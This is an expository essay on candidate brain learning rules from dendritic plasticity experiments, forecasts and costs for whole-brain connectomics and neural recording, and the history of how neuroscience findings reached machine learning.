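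Learning may change more than synaptic weights. According to the review *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, strengthening synapses in this part of the hippocampus also makes the dendrite around them more excitable. A learning rule that describes only the weights would leave out this change in excitability.

### Two rules in one neuron

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, found that synapses on different parts of the same neuron follow different rules. Most of the candidate rules, in their simplest form, apply one formula to every synapse on a neuron. Biologists already knew many of the molecular processes that alter synapses, but not what determines which synapses change, according to UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns*. The researchers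 used a microscope that can see into the living brain to follow individual synapses on pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the mouse cortex while the mice learned. These neurons have basal dendrites near the cell body and apical dendrites that reach towards the surface.

Basal synapses grew stronger if they were active when the neuron fired, as a Hebbian rule predicts. Apical synapses grew stronger if they were active together with neighbouring synapses. When the researchers blocked the neurons from firing, basal synapses strengthened less and apical synapses were unaffected.

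Suppose a synapse is active ten times. The neuron fires on eight of those occasions, but the neighbouring synapses are active on only one. The synapse should strengthen if it is on a basal dendrite, but probably wouldn't if it is on an apical dendrite. The formula that Mehta and colleagues fitted could describe the basal synapses but not the apical ones, because it has no term for the neighbours' activity.

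The basal result is compatible with several candidates. Burst-dependent plasticity, for example, also makes learning depend on the neuron's firing, but testing it would require separating bursts from single spikes. The apical result is harder to reconcile with at least one candidate, Kolen–Pollack learning. Because that rule gives forward and feedback synapses the same updates, the update to a feedback synapse is the error multiplied by the activity of the neuron that receives it. If apical synapses carry the feedback, blocking that neuron's firing should have disrupted their learning, and it didn't. The theory could be made more specific to fit this result, for example by proposing that many apical synapses carry something other than feedback, or that the dendrite's own voltage stands in for the neuron's activity.

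The evidence for the apical rule is also less complete than the evidence for the basal one. Blocking the neurons' firing showed that plasticity at apical synapses doesn't depend on it, but the link with neighbouring synapses is a correlation. A feedback signal that both activated several neighbours and caused them to strengthen would produce the same correlation.

Other experiments agree that location on the neuron matters:

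- Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards the uppermost dendrites of neurons in auditory cortex responded more strongly to sound, while the basal dendrites did not.
- *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* reports that when mice formed two linked memories of places close together in time, new synapses tended to appear on overlapping stretches of dendrite.
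- *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* followed inhibitory synapses in the hippocampus for two weeks. Fear learning rearranged those on the dendrites but stabilised those at the start of the axon, where a neuron generates its spikes.

Wright and colleagues may have found one rule operating in two different conditions. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* describes a long-standing hypothesis that calcium entering the dendrite controls learning, with moderate amounts weakening a synapse and large amounts strengthening it. Near the cell body, the neuron's own spikes might supply most of the calcium, while further away several neighbouring synapses might need to be active to supply it. If so, a theorist would need only one formula and a good description of the dendrites.

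### A teaching signal for each neuron

*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looked in the cortex for "vectorized" teaching signals. These differ from neuron to neuron, as in backpropagation, whereas a global reward is the same for every neuron.

Researchers usually cannot know what an individual neuron should do to improve an animal's performance. Francioni and colleagues solved this problem with a brain–computer interface. They chose two groups of four or five neurons, mixed together in the same patch of layer 5 of the cortex, and rewarded mice for changing the groups' activity. Because they set the reward rule, they knew how each neuron contributed to the reward.

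Suppose the reward depends on the activity of group A minus that of group B, and the mouse needs to raise this difference by 4. A global signal would be the same for both groups, whereas backpropagation would send +4 to the neurons in group A and −4 to those in group B. The groups occupy the same patch of tissue, so a signal that merely spread through it could not easily affect them in opposite ways.

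Francioni and colleagues report that the dendrites carried neuron-specific teaching signals. This is evidence against a global reward being the only guide to learning in these neurons. It also supports the general idea behind burst-dependent plasticity, that a neuron can receive ordinary input in one set of dendrites and teaching signals in another. But a neuron's spikes also travel back into its dendrites, so the interpretation depends on how well researchers can separate incoming teaching signals from the neuron's own activity.

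The result does little to distinguish between the remaining candidates. Feedback alignment and target propagation also give each neuron its own signal, and Francioni and colleagues point out that modern reinforcement learning does too. But the researchers knew the objective in advance, which avoids a problem that makes many other measurements ambiguous. They carried out in living mice the kind of test that had previously been run in simulations.

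### Small experiments and large maps

The small experiments have clearly been more useful for identifying a learning rule. The mice in the brain–computer experiment controlled at most ten neurons, yet the results bear more directly on credit assignment than recordings of 75,000 neurons in a mouse watching films. This is mainly because the experimenters intervened. They triggered a plateau, blocked a neuron's firing or decided which neurons' activity would earn a reward, and then measured how the animal or its synapses changed.

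The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody designed MICrONS or the brain-wide recordings mainly to identify a learning rule. Both are public resources, and other researchers have only begun to analyse them. They also provide information that small experiments can't. For example, identifying which neurons send signals to the apical dendrites requires a wiring map.

The small experiments also have a serious weakness, because their results are hard to combine. The plateau experiments took place in the hippocampus, Wright and colleagues studied layers 2 and 3, and Francioni and colleagues studied layer 5. The animals did different tasks, and the researchers measured different things. The results could all be aspects of one algorithm, or the brain could use several. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment in different areas, including frontal areas involved in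 planning, where the evidence for uniformity is weakest. None of the results is a learning algorithm that an engineer could run.

The data-first view is therefore more convincing as a case for recordings of learning than as a case for larger static maps. The most useful dataset would track synapses and activity together, from before an animal starts a task until after it has mastered it. Such data are difficult to collect. *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* followed synapses in mouse motor cortex for weeks, using a fluorescent sensor that detects the release of the chemical glutamate at a synapse. The sensor shows when a synapse is active, but it doesn't directly measure how strongly the receiving neuron responds.

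Researchers can combine the two approaches. The MICrONS team recorded a living mouse first, mapped the same tissue afterwards, and matched more than 15,000 neurons by hand between the two datasets. That mouse watched films while it was recorded, but the same procedure could be used on a mouse learning a new task. Researchers could then use the map to trace where the feedback to each neuron came from, and the recordings to see what happened when it arrived.

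## How soon complete brain maps and large recordings could arrive

Researchers can already record neural activity from a cubic millimetre of a mouse's cortex and then map the wiring of the same tissue. Most forecasts are for a wiring map of the whole mouse brain, which is about 500 times larger than that sample, and they range from the end of 2029 to 2038. A human map would take longer. No existing technology can record every neuron in a mammal's brain at once.

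### Where the time and money go

Microscopes record tissue as voxels, the three-dimensional version of pixels. To follow the thinnest fibres, the voxels can be only a few tens of nanometres wide, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). With electron microscopes, the work has four steps:

1. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals so that it keeps its structure, then slice it. Electrons don't travel far through tissue, so the slices have to be extremely thin, and any material lost at a cut makes it harder to follow an axon into the next slice.
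2. Electron microscopes photograph every slice.
3. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice.
4. Human proofreaders look for the software's mistakes and correct them.

The usual cost figures come from *Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the British research charity Wellcome. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Andrew Payne, the founder of E11 Bio, adapts the rest of Wellcome's estimate in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024), which puts aligning the images and tracing the neurons at $400 million a year for two years, and proofreading at $7–21 billion.

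Balwit writes in *Barcoding Brains* that the microscopes would have to capture 3.2 billion voxels a second. Over five years that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, enough to cover 500 cubic millimetres with voxels 10 nanometres wide. At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Payne says that storing them in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so he expects researchers to compress the data as they collect it.

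Proofreading takes so much work because tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. It breaks one neuron into pieces, or it joins two neurons together and assigns one neuron's synapses to the other. Wellcome estimated that correcting a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, or 10,000 full-time proofreaders working for a decade. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. This seems realistic, since experts correcting a sample of human cortex needed more than three and a half hours per neuron.

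The dollar figure is less reliable, because Payne also gives the cost of proofreading as $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would come to $14–30 billion rather than $7–21 billion. The safest reading is roughly ten billion dollars, nearly all of it for proofreading.

Even that may be out of date. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that the latest tracing software has cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more. They conclude that proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it. If this held for a whole mouse brain, and the other estimates stayed the same, the total would fall to about $1.2–1.4 billion. But elsewhere in the report they repeat the older claim that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost. Nobody has shown that the new software works as well on axons that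 cross an entire brain.

### Swollen tissue and barcoded neurons

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that its fine details are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Researchers soak a piece of brain in a gel much like the absorbent material in nappies, attach the brain's proteins to the gel and add water. The gel swells and pulls the proteins apart evenly. After sixteenfold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough to tell them apart with a light microscope.

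Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach in LICONN (2025), short for light-microscopy-based connectomics. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it allowed dense tracing of the neurons in about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Imaging took six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, and 74 microscopes would need five years. Using that many is plausible because light microscopes can be much cheaper than electron microscopes. Handling the tissue might be harder, since a mouse brain enlarged sixteenfold in every direction would have a volume of about two litres.

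Some light microscopes are faster, but so far they resolve less detail. One system, ExA-SPIM, costs about $175,000 to $250,000 and has imaged entire mouse brains in 24 hours per colour channel. It can resolve details down to about 250 nanometres across, which is far too coarse for tracing every neuron.

Light microscopy also lets researchers mark chosen proteins in the expanded tissue, using antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes. E11 Bio uses the same technique to help with proofreading. In its method, PRISM, viruses carry the genes for 18 protein tags into the brain, and each neuron produces a random subset of them. Researchers then apply different antibodies in turn to see which tags each fragment contains.

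Each tag is either present or absent, so 18 tags allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 barcodes. When the software can no longer follow an axon, it can search further along for a fragment with the same barcode. Zanichelli and colleagues say that PRISM made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than single-colour methods in a test on mouse hippocampus, and that it could match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

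Mapping a whole mouse brain would require more barcodes. Even if all 262,144 were equally common, each would appear in about 270 of the mouse's neurons. This matters little in a small sample, where two neighbours will rarely share a barcode, but an axon that crosses the brain passes many more cells and is more likely to meet one with the same barcode. Payne wants to increase the number of barcodes to millions or billions. The PRISM test also expanded the tissue only fivefold, and he plans to combine PRISM with methods such as LICONN. Most of the methods needed for a cheap map of a mouse brain exist separately, but nobody has made them work together on a large piece of tissue.

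### From a fly to a human

| Brain or sample | Neurons | Volume | State of the map in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult fruit fly (FlyWire, 2024) | About 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Complete, after 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Block of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | About 84,000 to 120,000, depending on the count | 0.93 mm³ | Traced by software, with more than 1,700 axons proofread |
| Whole mouse | About 70 million | 420–500 mm³ | Projects under way on pieces of 10 mm³ |
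| Macaque | About 6 billion | About 104,000 mm³ | Small samples of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1.2 million mm³ | One sample of about 1 mm³, with 104 neurons proofread at its release |

Most of these figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The macaque's neuron count comes from Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2007), and its brain volume is calculated from the estimate that an image of its brain would fill 208 exabytes.

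The State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025) gives the volume of a mouse brain as 420–460 mm³, while other sources round it to 500 mm³. A whole mouse brain is about 450 to 540 times the size of the MICrONS block. The five electron microscopes that imaged the block in about six months would need roughly 250 years to image a whole mouse brain, so Wellcome's estimate of 20 microscopes for five years depends on much faster machines.

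The step from mapping a fly brain to mapping a mouse brain is harder than you would expect from counting neurons. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but Balwit quotes Wellcome's estimate that it has over 10,000 times as much wiring. On average, each mouse neuron therefore has about 20 times as much wiring for software to trace and people to check.

### When a whole mouse might be finished

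The next step for electron microscopy is to image a piece of mouse brain about ten times the size of the MICrONS block. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, which put $150 million into 11 projects over five years. A $33 million project led by Harvard aims to map 10 mm³ of mouse hippocampus. Another, led by the Allen Institute, aims to image up to 10 mm³ of a loop that runs through the cortex, the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) and the thalamus. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, changes in NIH's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected the Harvard project, although its technical work appears to be continuing without NIH support.

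BRAIN CONNECTS mainly funds tools and won't by itself produce a map of a whole mouse brain. One of the projects it funds will use two electron microscopes with 91 beams each, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging an entire mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes. Scaling up proportionally from that project would give closer to 100, so they may be assuming that imaging takes up only part of the five years.

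In 2023, Wellcome recommended that the field aim for a complete map of the mouse brain in 10 to 15 years (2033 to 2038), a target that depended on new investment. Wellcome provided some of that investment in 2024, when it funded a project at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge to map complete vertebrate brains, eventually including a mouse's (*Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, 2024).

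Payne predicted in December 2024 that a map of the mouse brain based on light microscopy could take five years. Balwit reports that E11 Bio hopes to deliver it with partners for $100 million, about a hundredth of Wellcome's estimate. The plan is to increase the volume of tissue imaged about tenfold every year. PRISM's hippocampus test covered about 0.01 mm³, so imaging a 500 mm³ mouse brain would require a 50,000-fold increase, which would take about 4.7 years at that rate.

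The arithmetic is correct, but the growth rate is ambitious. A leading reconstruction of mouse cortex in 2019, by Motta and colleagues, covered about 0.0005 mm³. The MICrONS block, published in 2025, is roughly 1,900 times larger, so volumes grew about 3.5-fold a year. Proofreaders have corrected only a small part of the MICrONS block. If E11 Bio's volumes also grew 3.5-fold a year from 2025, it would reach a whole mouse brain in about 2034, near the early end of Wellcome's range. Barcoding may well allow faster progress, but the mid-2030s seems a more reasonable central guess than 2029.

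IFP, an American think tank, has published an even more ambitious proposal from a co-founder of Convergent Research and the head of E11 Bio. They want Congress to spend $150 million on mapping the brains of five small mammals in five years, with a complete map of a male mouse brain by the end of the second year. They chose species with contrasting social instincts, including the monogamous prairie vole and the naked mole-rat, mainly because they hope to learn about innate drives. The plan depends on each additional brain costing little to map, since the same equipment could process one after another.

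*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping each neuron falling from about $16,000 for the original worm map in 1986 towards about $1 by 2030. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, so the forecast requires another hundredfold fall in about five years, whereas the previous 160-fold fall took nearly four decades. Wellcome's figure of $7–21 billion for proofreading a mouse brain map works out at $100–300 per neuron. At $1 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $70 million and a human brain $86 billion. But neurons in worms and young fish are much smaller than those in mammals, so progress on those animals may be a poor guide to what a mouse neuron will cost.

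The people predicting the fastest progress are also seeking money to achieve it. Payne probably knows more about PRISM's prospects than any outsider, but he also wrote his essay to attract partners. Wellcome also has an interest in connectomics because it funds the field, but its estimate doesn't favour any one company's method.

### A primate this decade and a human in the next

In 2023 Byrnes wrote that he was "not crazy to hope" for whole-brain maps of primates in the 2020s and of humans in the 2030s, if everything went well. A software engineer from a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that this was wrong. Based on conversations with neuroscientist colleagues, the engineer thought a mouse map in roughly a decade was possible but somewhat optimistic, and that primate maps might follow within a few decades. Byrnes answered that he had only meant his timeline wasn't impossible. He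 agreed that existing methods would not scale without an enormous amount of money, and said he was thinking of barcoding.

Three years later, the engineer's estimate looks much better. In September 2025 the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was still the MICrONS block. If E11 Bio finished a mouse brain exactly at its deadline, the end of 2029, it would have no time left in the decade for a primate. Even the brain of a marmoset, a small monkey, has about 12 times the volume of a mouse's, and a macaque's has about 200 times. The engineer's estimate of ten years for a mouse brain gives 2033, the start of Wellcome's range, and nothing since 2023 suggests that this is too pessimistic.

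Those hoping for a human brain map in the 2030s still have more than a decade, but the obstacles are severe. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. Google Research says that a human map could involve up to a zettabyte of data, a thousand times more than a mouse map, and that this is beyond existing technology. Even at $1 per neuron, a human map would cost $86 billion. If a mouse map were finished in the mid-2030s, only a few years of the decade would remain to build an operation more than a thousand times larger.

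Eon Systems, a San Francisco company whose stated goal is human whole brain emulation, is much more optimistic. Byrnes has said its hopes for a human map are far beyond anyone else's, although the people he met there seemed serious and experienced. Philip Shiu, the first author of a simulation of the whole fly brain and a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation Report, has joined the company, according to *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*. Byrnes doubts that Eon can turn a map into a working emulation without first understanding the brain's algorithms, but he hopes it succeeds in making the map. Eon hasn't published its scanning plans in enough detail for outsiders to judge the timetable.

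### How fast recordings are growing

Mapping has a large practical advantage over recording because it is done on dead tissue. A laboratory can take years to image one brain, but it can record neural activity only while the animal is alive.

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years. More recent figures imply faster growth. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that recordings now capture about 100 times more neurons than was possible 25 years ago, which means doubling every 3.8 years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a measure combining the number of neurons with how often each is sampled has increased about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years.

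If a trend continues, the time needed to reach a target is:

years = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current number)

Electrodes can record roughly 3,000 neurons at once, and a mouse brain has 70 million, about 23,000 times as many. Recording all of them at once would take 14.5 more doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 23,000), or 102 years at one doubling every seven years.

How soon complete brain maps and large recordings could arrive depends heavily on the technology. The table below is based on descriptions from Zanichelli and colleagues, with phrases such as "a few hundred" converted to round numbers, so the results are rough.

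| | Electrodes | Calcium imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once in 2008 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Neurons recorded at once in 2025 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| Doubling time | 5.1 years | 2.0 years |
| Doublings needed to reach a whole mouse | 14.5 | 6.1 |
| Years needed if the trend continues | 74 | 12 |

Combining the number of neurons from either column with the doubling time from the other gives about 30 years, but that figure applies to neither technology. A chart that plots both technologies on one line has a similar problem, because much of the apparent growth comes from the one-time switch from electrodes to imaging.

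Electrodes and imaging also measure different things. Electrodes detect individual spikes to within a millisecond and can reach deep into the brain, but they record from few cells. Imaging set the record of about a million mouse neurons, but it sampled each neuron only twice a second. To compare the two methods, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the number of samples per second, which they cap at 200. Imaging then scores 2 million and electrodes score 600,000, so imaging's 333-fold lead in neurons shrinks to about threefold.

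The 12-year figure for imaging is not a forecast either. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can see individual neurons only about 1 to 1.5 mm below the surface. Past growth came largely from covering more of the top of the cortex, and that source of growth will end long before imaging reaches the hypothalamus. Zanichelli and colleagues think ultrasound might eventually make whole-brain recording possible in animals as large as mice, through ultrasonic imaging or through "neural dust", tiny sensors scattered around the brain. They add that all of these approaches still face substantial engineering challenges.

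### Which of this would help to explain learning

A complete mouse map would be most useful for questions about architecture, including Marblestone's about prefrontal cortex, but it would show only one animal's brain at a single moment. A human map would add the wiring of areas that are small or missing in mice, but it would also be static.

Recording from every neuron isn't necessary either. In Nayebi's simulations, several hundred units observed at intervals during training were enough to tell the candidate learning rules apart. The length and precision of the recordings matter more. Calcium imaging can follow the same neurons for months, but its signal is too slow to separate many individual spikes, which makes burst-dependent plasticity hard to test. Voltage imaging detects the spikes directly. In the mouse cortex, it has followed more than 300 neurons at 400 samples a second for over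 20 minutes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. That is long enough to watch some kinds of learning begin, but far too short for a skill that takes weeks to learn. Extending these recordings would probably do more to identify a learning rule than increasing the number of neurons from a million to ten million.

Small maps could also help before a whole mouse brain has been mapped. Wellcome says that getting the most out of a complete map will require many smaller maps of tissue in which researchers have also recorded activity or labelled molecules. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers can't map the same animal before and after it learns. They would have to compare trained mice with untrained ones, and map enough of each to separate the effects of training from ordinary differences between individuals. Ten blocks of one cubic millimetre from each group would total 20 mm³, about 4%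 of the volume of one mouse brain.

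## How long neuroscience findings have taken to reach machine learning

Once neuroscientists learn something useful from a brain map or recording, engineers still have to turn it into software. Past cases give some idea of how long that takes. In computer vision, the usual example, the first algorithm based on the neuroscience finding came 18 years after it, a working system came 9 years after that algorithm, and wide use came 50 years after the finding. In reinforcement learning, another common example, engineers had a central algorithm nine years before neuroscientists reported that it matched a signal in the brain.

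### From cat neurons to AlexNet

*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reports recordings from 303 neurons in anaesthetised cats, made while patterns of light were projected onto a screen. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of the neurons as "simple" and 70 as "complex". A typical simple cell responded to a narrow slit of light at one place and one angle, and tilting the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly weakened or abolished the response. Many complex cells also needed a slit at the right angle, but its exact position mattered much less. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that information passes from simple cells to complex cells, and later extended this hierarchy to cells that respond to more complicated features.

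Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a network with a similar hierarchy. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes its "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, and "C-cells", modelled on complex cells. Each S-cell detects a feature, such as a vertical line, in one place, and copies of it with identical incoming weights detect the same feature everywhere else in the image. A C-cell responds if any of the copies in a small neighbourhood is active, so shifting the line slightly makes little difference. Later layers do the same with larger neighbourhoods and more complicated features, until the cells in the last layer respond to a whole shape wherever it appears.

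Fukushima needed more than Hubel and Wiesel's data to arrive at this design. He had already cited their 1962 paper in *Cognitron* (1975), but that network treated the same shape in two positions as two different shapes. He later fixed this by adding the identical copies. In the 1970s, other researchers also found cells in monkeys that respond to things like the silhouette of a monkey's hand, almost regardless of position. Fukushima used these results to justify extending the hierarchy further than Hubel and Wiesel had.

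The copies were largely a guess. Fukushima wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses stay identical in this way as they learn, and he knew of experiments that contradicted the simple hierarchy. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) argues that the evidence was against the copies from the start. In Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 recordings, simple cells responded to regions that varied in shape and symmetry and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1974 that these regions get larger away from the centre of gaze.

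Identical copies of a detector were one of the least brain-like parts of the design, but also one of the most valuable, because they greatly reduce the number of weights a network has to learn. Suppose a detector takes input from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, so it has 25 incoming weights. A 16 × 16 image has 12 × 12 = 144 positions for the patch. Learning a separate detector for each position would require 3,600 weights, but identical copies require only 25.

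The neocognitron still lacked a good way to learn. It strengthened the inputs of whichever cells responded most strongly, without using labels for the images. This can group similar patterns, but unlike backpropagation, it doesn't train the early layers to detect features that help distinguish a 1 from a 7. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, 1989) described a network in which backpropagation trained every layer, whereas earlier work had used hand-chosen weights in the first few layers. The paper reported a 1% error rate on digits from US zip codes when the network was allowed to reject about 9% of the images. This was a working convolutional network, the type that later came to dominate computer vision.

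Convolutional networks took another 23 years to come into wide use. In 2012 AlexNet, a much larger convolutional network, won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin after training on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Gershman attributes their rise to more computing power and larger datasets. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* reports that networks with dozens or hundreds of layers weren't practical until the 2010s, when computer scientists learned to run many calculations at the same time.

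| Stage | Length | What was missing | What supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 to 1980 | 18 years | A network that learns features and tolerates shifts in position | Fukushima's modelling, with some help from recordings in monkeys |
| 1980 to 1989 | 9 years | A way to train all the layers for a task | Backpropagation |
| 1989 to 2012 | 23 years | Enough computing power and labelled images | Graphics chips and large online photo collections |

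Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation arrived 27 years after Hubel and Wiesel's paper, and AlexNet 50 years after. A lack of neuroscience may explain part of the first stage, but it doesn't explain the other two.

Engineers might also have reached the same design without the cat experiments. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio justify identical weights on the grounds that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere. They credit the technique to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who worked on backpropagation. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), by LeCun and other colleagues, likewise presents the architecture as a way of building in knowledge about the task, though it also cites Fukushima. The cat experiments probably saved engineers some time, but nobody can say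 how much.

### Reward prediction came before the dopamine match

Temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement-learning method that Richard Sutton set out in a 1988 paper, solves a difficulty that arises when the reward comes late. Instead of waiting for the final outcome, the system compares each prediction with the next one:

error = reward now + next prediction − current prediction

The system then moves the current prediction slightly towards the corrected value. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell predicts food worth 10 units. An experimenter shows the dog a light followed by the bell, without giving any food. When the bell sounds, the error for the light is 0 + 10 − 0 = 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the light's predicted value rises from 0 to 1, although no food has ever followed it. A rule that compared the light's predicted value only with the food that followed would have left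 that value at 0.

Animals do learn this way, and psychologists call the effect second-order conditioning. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) uses this effect to argue that the development of temporal-difference learning was inseparable from research on animals. Sutton and his collaborator Andrew Barto knew that research well and published models of conditioning.

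Gershman thinks the animal data only weakly inspired temporal-difference learning. He compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with a chapter they published in 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the algorithm. He argues that if the data had been a powerful source of the algorithm, Sutton and Barto should have found it by 1981. In his account, they first had to work out what problem a learner faces when rewards are delayed, and this then improved their models of animals.

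His comparison is good evidence that Sutton and Barto didn't need more data. It is weaker evidence that the data didn't help, since a puzzling experiment can guide someone's thinking for years before they can explain the result. Either way, the experiments measured behaviour, and Sutton didn't need recordings from neurons, let alone a wiring map.

In 1997, when the temporal-difference algorithm was already nine years old, Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys resembles the algorithm's error signal. The neurons fire more when a reward is unexpected. After training, they respond to the cue that predicts the reward rather than to the reward itself, and they fire less than usual if the reward doesn't arrive. This match gave neuroscientists a much better theory of dopamine and may have made AI researchers more confident in reinforcement learning, but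 it came too late to have inspired the algorithm.

Even so, Zador and colleagues cite the 1997 paper among the work on behaviour and neural activity that they say inspired reinforcement learning. The other two works they cite are on animal behaviour, which is a more plausible inspiration given the dates. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* traces much of reinforcement learning to control theory and dynamic programming, mathematical methods for choosing a sequence of actions, and describes the dopamine result as a later convergence.

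### Replay in computers and in rats

Experience replay has a similar history. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin had reinforcement-learning programs store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, so that they could learn more from each one. In 1994 neuroscientists reported that hippocampal neurons that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept.

DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games combined replay with a deep network and a form of temporal-difference learning. Replay trained the network on old frames drawn at random, because training on a long run of almost identical frames makes learning unstable. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes the system as partly a digital echo of hippocampal replay and dopamine-based learning, and suggests it was the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI.

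Hassabis and colleagues go further and say that theories of memory "directly inspired" experience replay. The theory they discuss, which McClelland and colleagues published in 1995, proposes that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them so that the cortex can learn from them slowly. Lin's method is three years older, so this theory can't have been its source. Influence also ran from machine learning to neuroscience. As Hassabis and colleagues explain, the theory was partly a response to the tendency of artificial networks to forget an old task when they learn a new one.

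The claim is more plausible as an explanation of why DeepMind chose replay. Demis Hassabis studied the hippocampus before he co-founded the company, and evidence that the brain does something similar could have persuaded his team to try a twenty-year-old technique. The team's papers are consistent with both accounts. The 2013 paper credits the technique to Lin, while the longer 2015 version in *Nature* also calls it biologically inspired. If the brain evidence did influence the choice, neuroscience made a valuable contribution even though it didn't supply the algorithm.

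### Rectifiers, protected weights and transformers

A rectified linear unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Fukushima's 1980 network contained this function, and he described his cells' outputs as non-negative quantities, like the firing rates of real neurons. But the function became standard in deep learning only after about 2010. In the papers that popularised it, Nair and Hinton (2010) derived it as an approximation to a large group of on–off units, while Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) justified it partly by the way real neurons fire.

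The rectified linear function probably spread because it works well with backpropagation. As the error travels backwards, each layer multiplies it by the slope of the unit's response curve. For the S-shaped curve that many earlier networks used, the slope is never more than 0.25, so ten layers can shrink the error by a factor of about a million, leaving aside the effect of the weights. An active rectified linear unit has a slope of 1, so it doesn't shrink the error. This advantage is unrelated to why neurons can't have negative firing rates.

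Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, is a better example of recent neuroscience influencing an algorithm. Experiments on mice had shown that some synapses grow during learning and stay enlarged for months, even when the mice learn other tasks. When researchers reversed these changes, the mice lost the skill. Hassabis and colleagues say these findings inspired the algorithm, which slows learning in the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

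The algorithm adds a penalty for moving an important weight away from its old value. In an invented example, a weight has settled at 3 for the old task, and the new task would work best with 5. The network minimises:

(w − 5)² + k(w − 3)²

Here w is the weight and k is its importance for the old task. The weight moves to about 4.8 if k is 0.1, but only to 3.2 if k is 9. The idea of protecting important connections matches the biology, but the 2017 paper derived its formula for k from Bayesian statistics. The idea reached machine learning quickly, about eight years after a 2009 study of mouse synapses and sooner after some later studies. Its quick adoption doesn't mean the problem is solved, since Marblestone points out that AI systems still don't learn fully continuously.

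Transformers owe little to the brain, as even Marblestone agrees. Their central mechanism is called attention, and Zador and colleagues describe attention-based networks as loosely inspired by attention in the brain. That is true of some earlier networks, which looked at one part of an image at a time, much as people move their eyes around a scene. Engineers later used attention to choose which words to consult during translation, and "Attention Is All You Need" built on that work when it introduced the transformer in 2017. The paper argued for the new design because it translated better and trained faster on parallel hardware.

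### How much credit neuroscience deserves

Hassabis and colleagues argue that deep learning and reinforcement learning grew out of neuroscience. Zador and colleagues call neuroscience a key driver of AI and ask for large investments in research that combines the two. Gershman concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that most of the specific ideas moved from AI to neuroscience.

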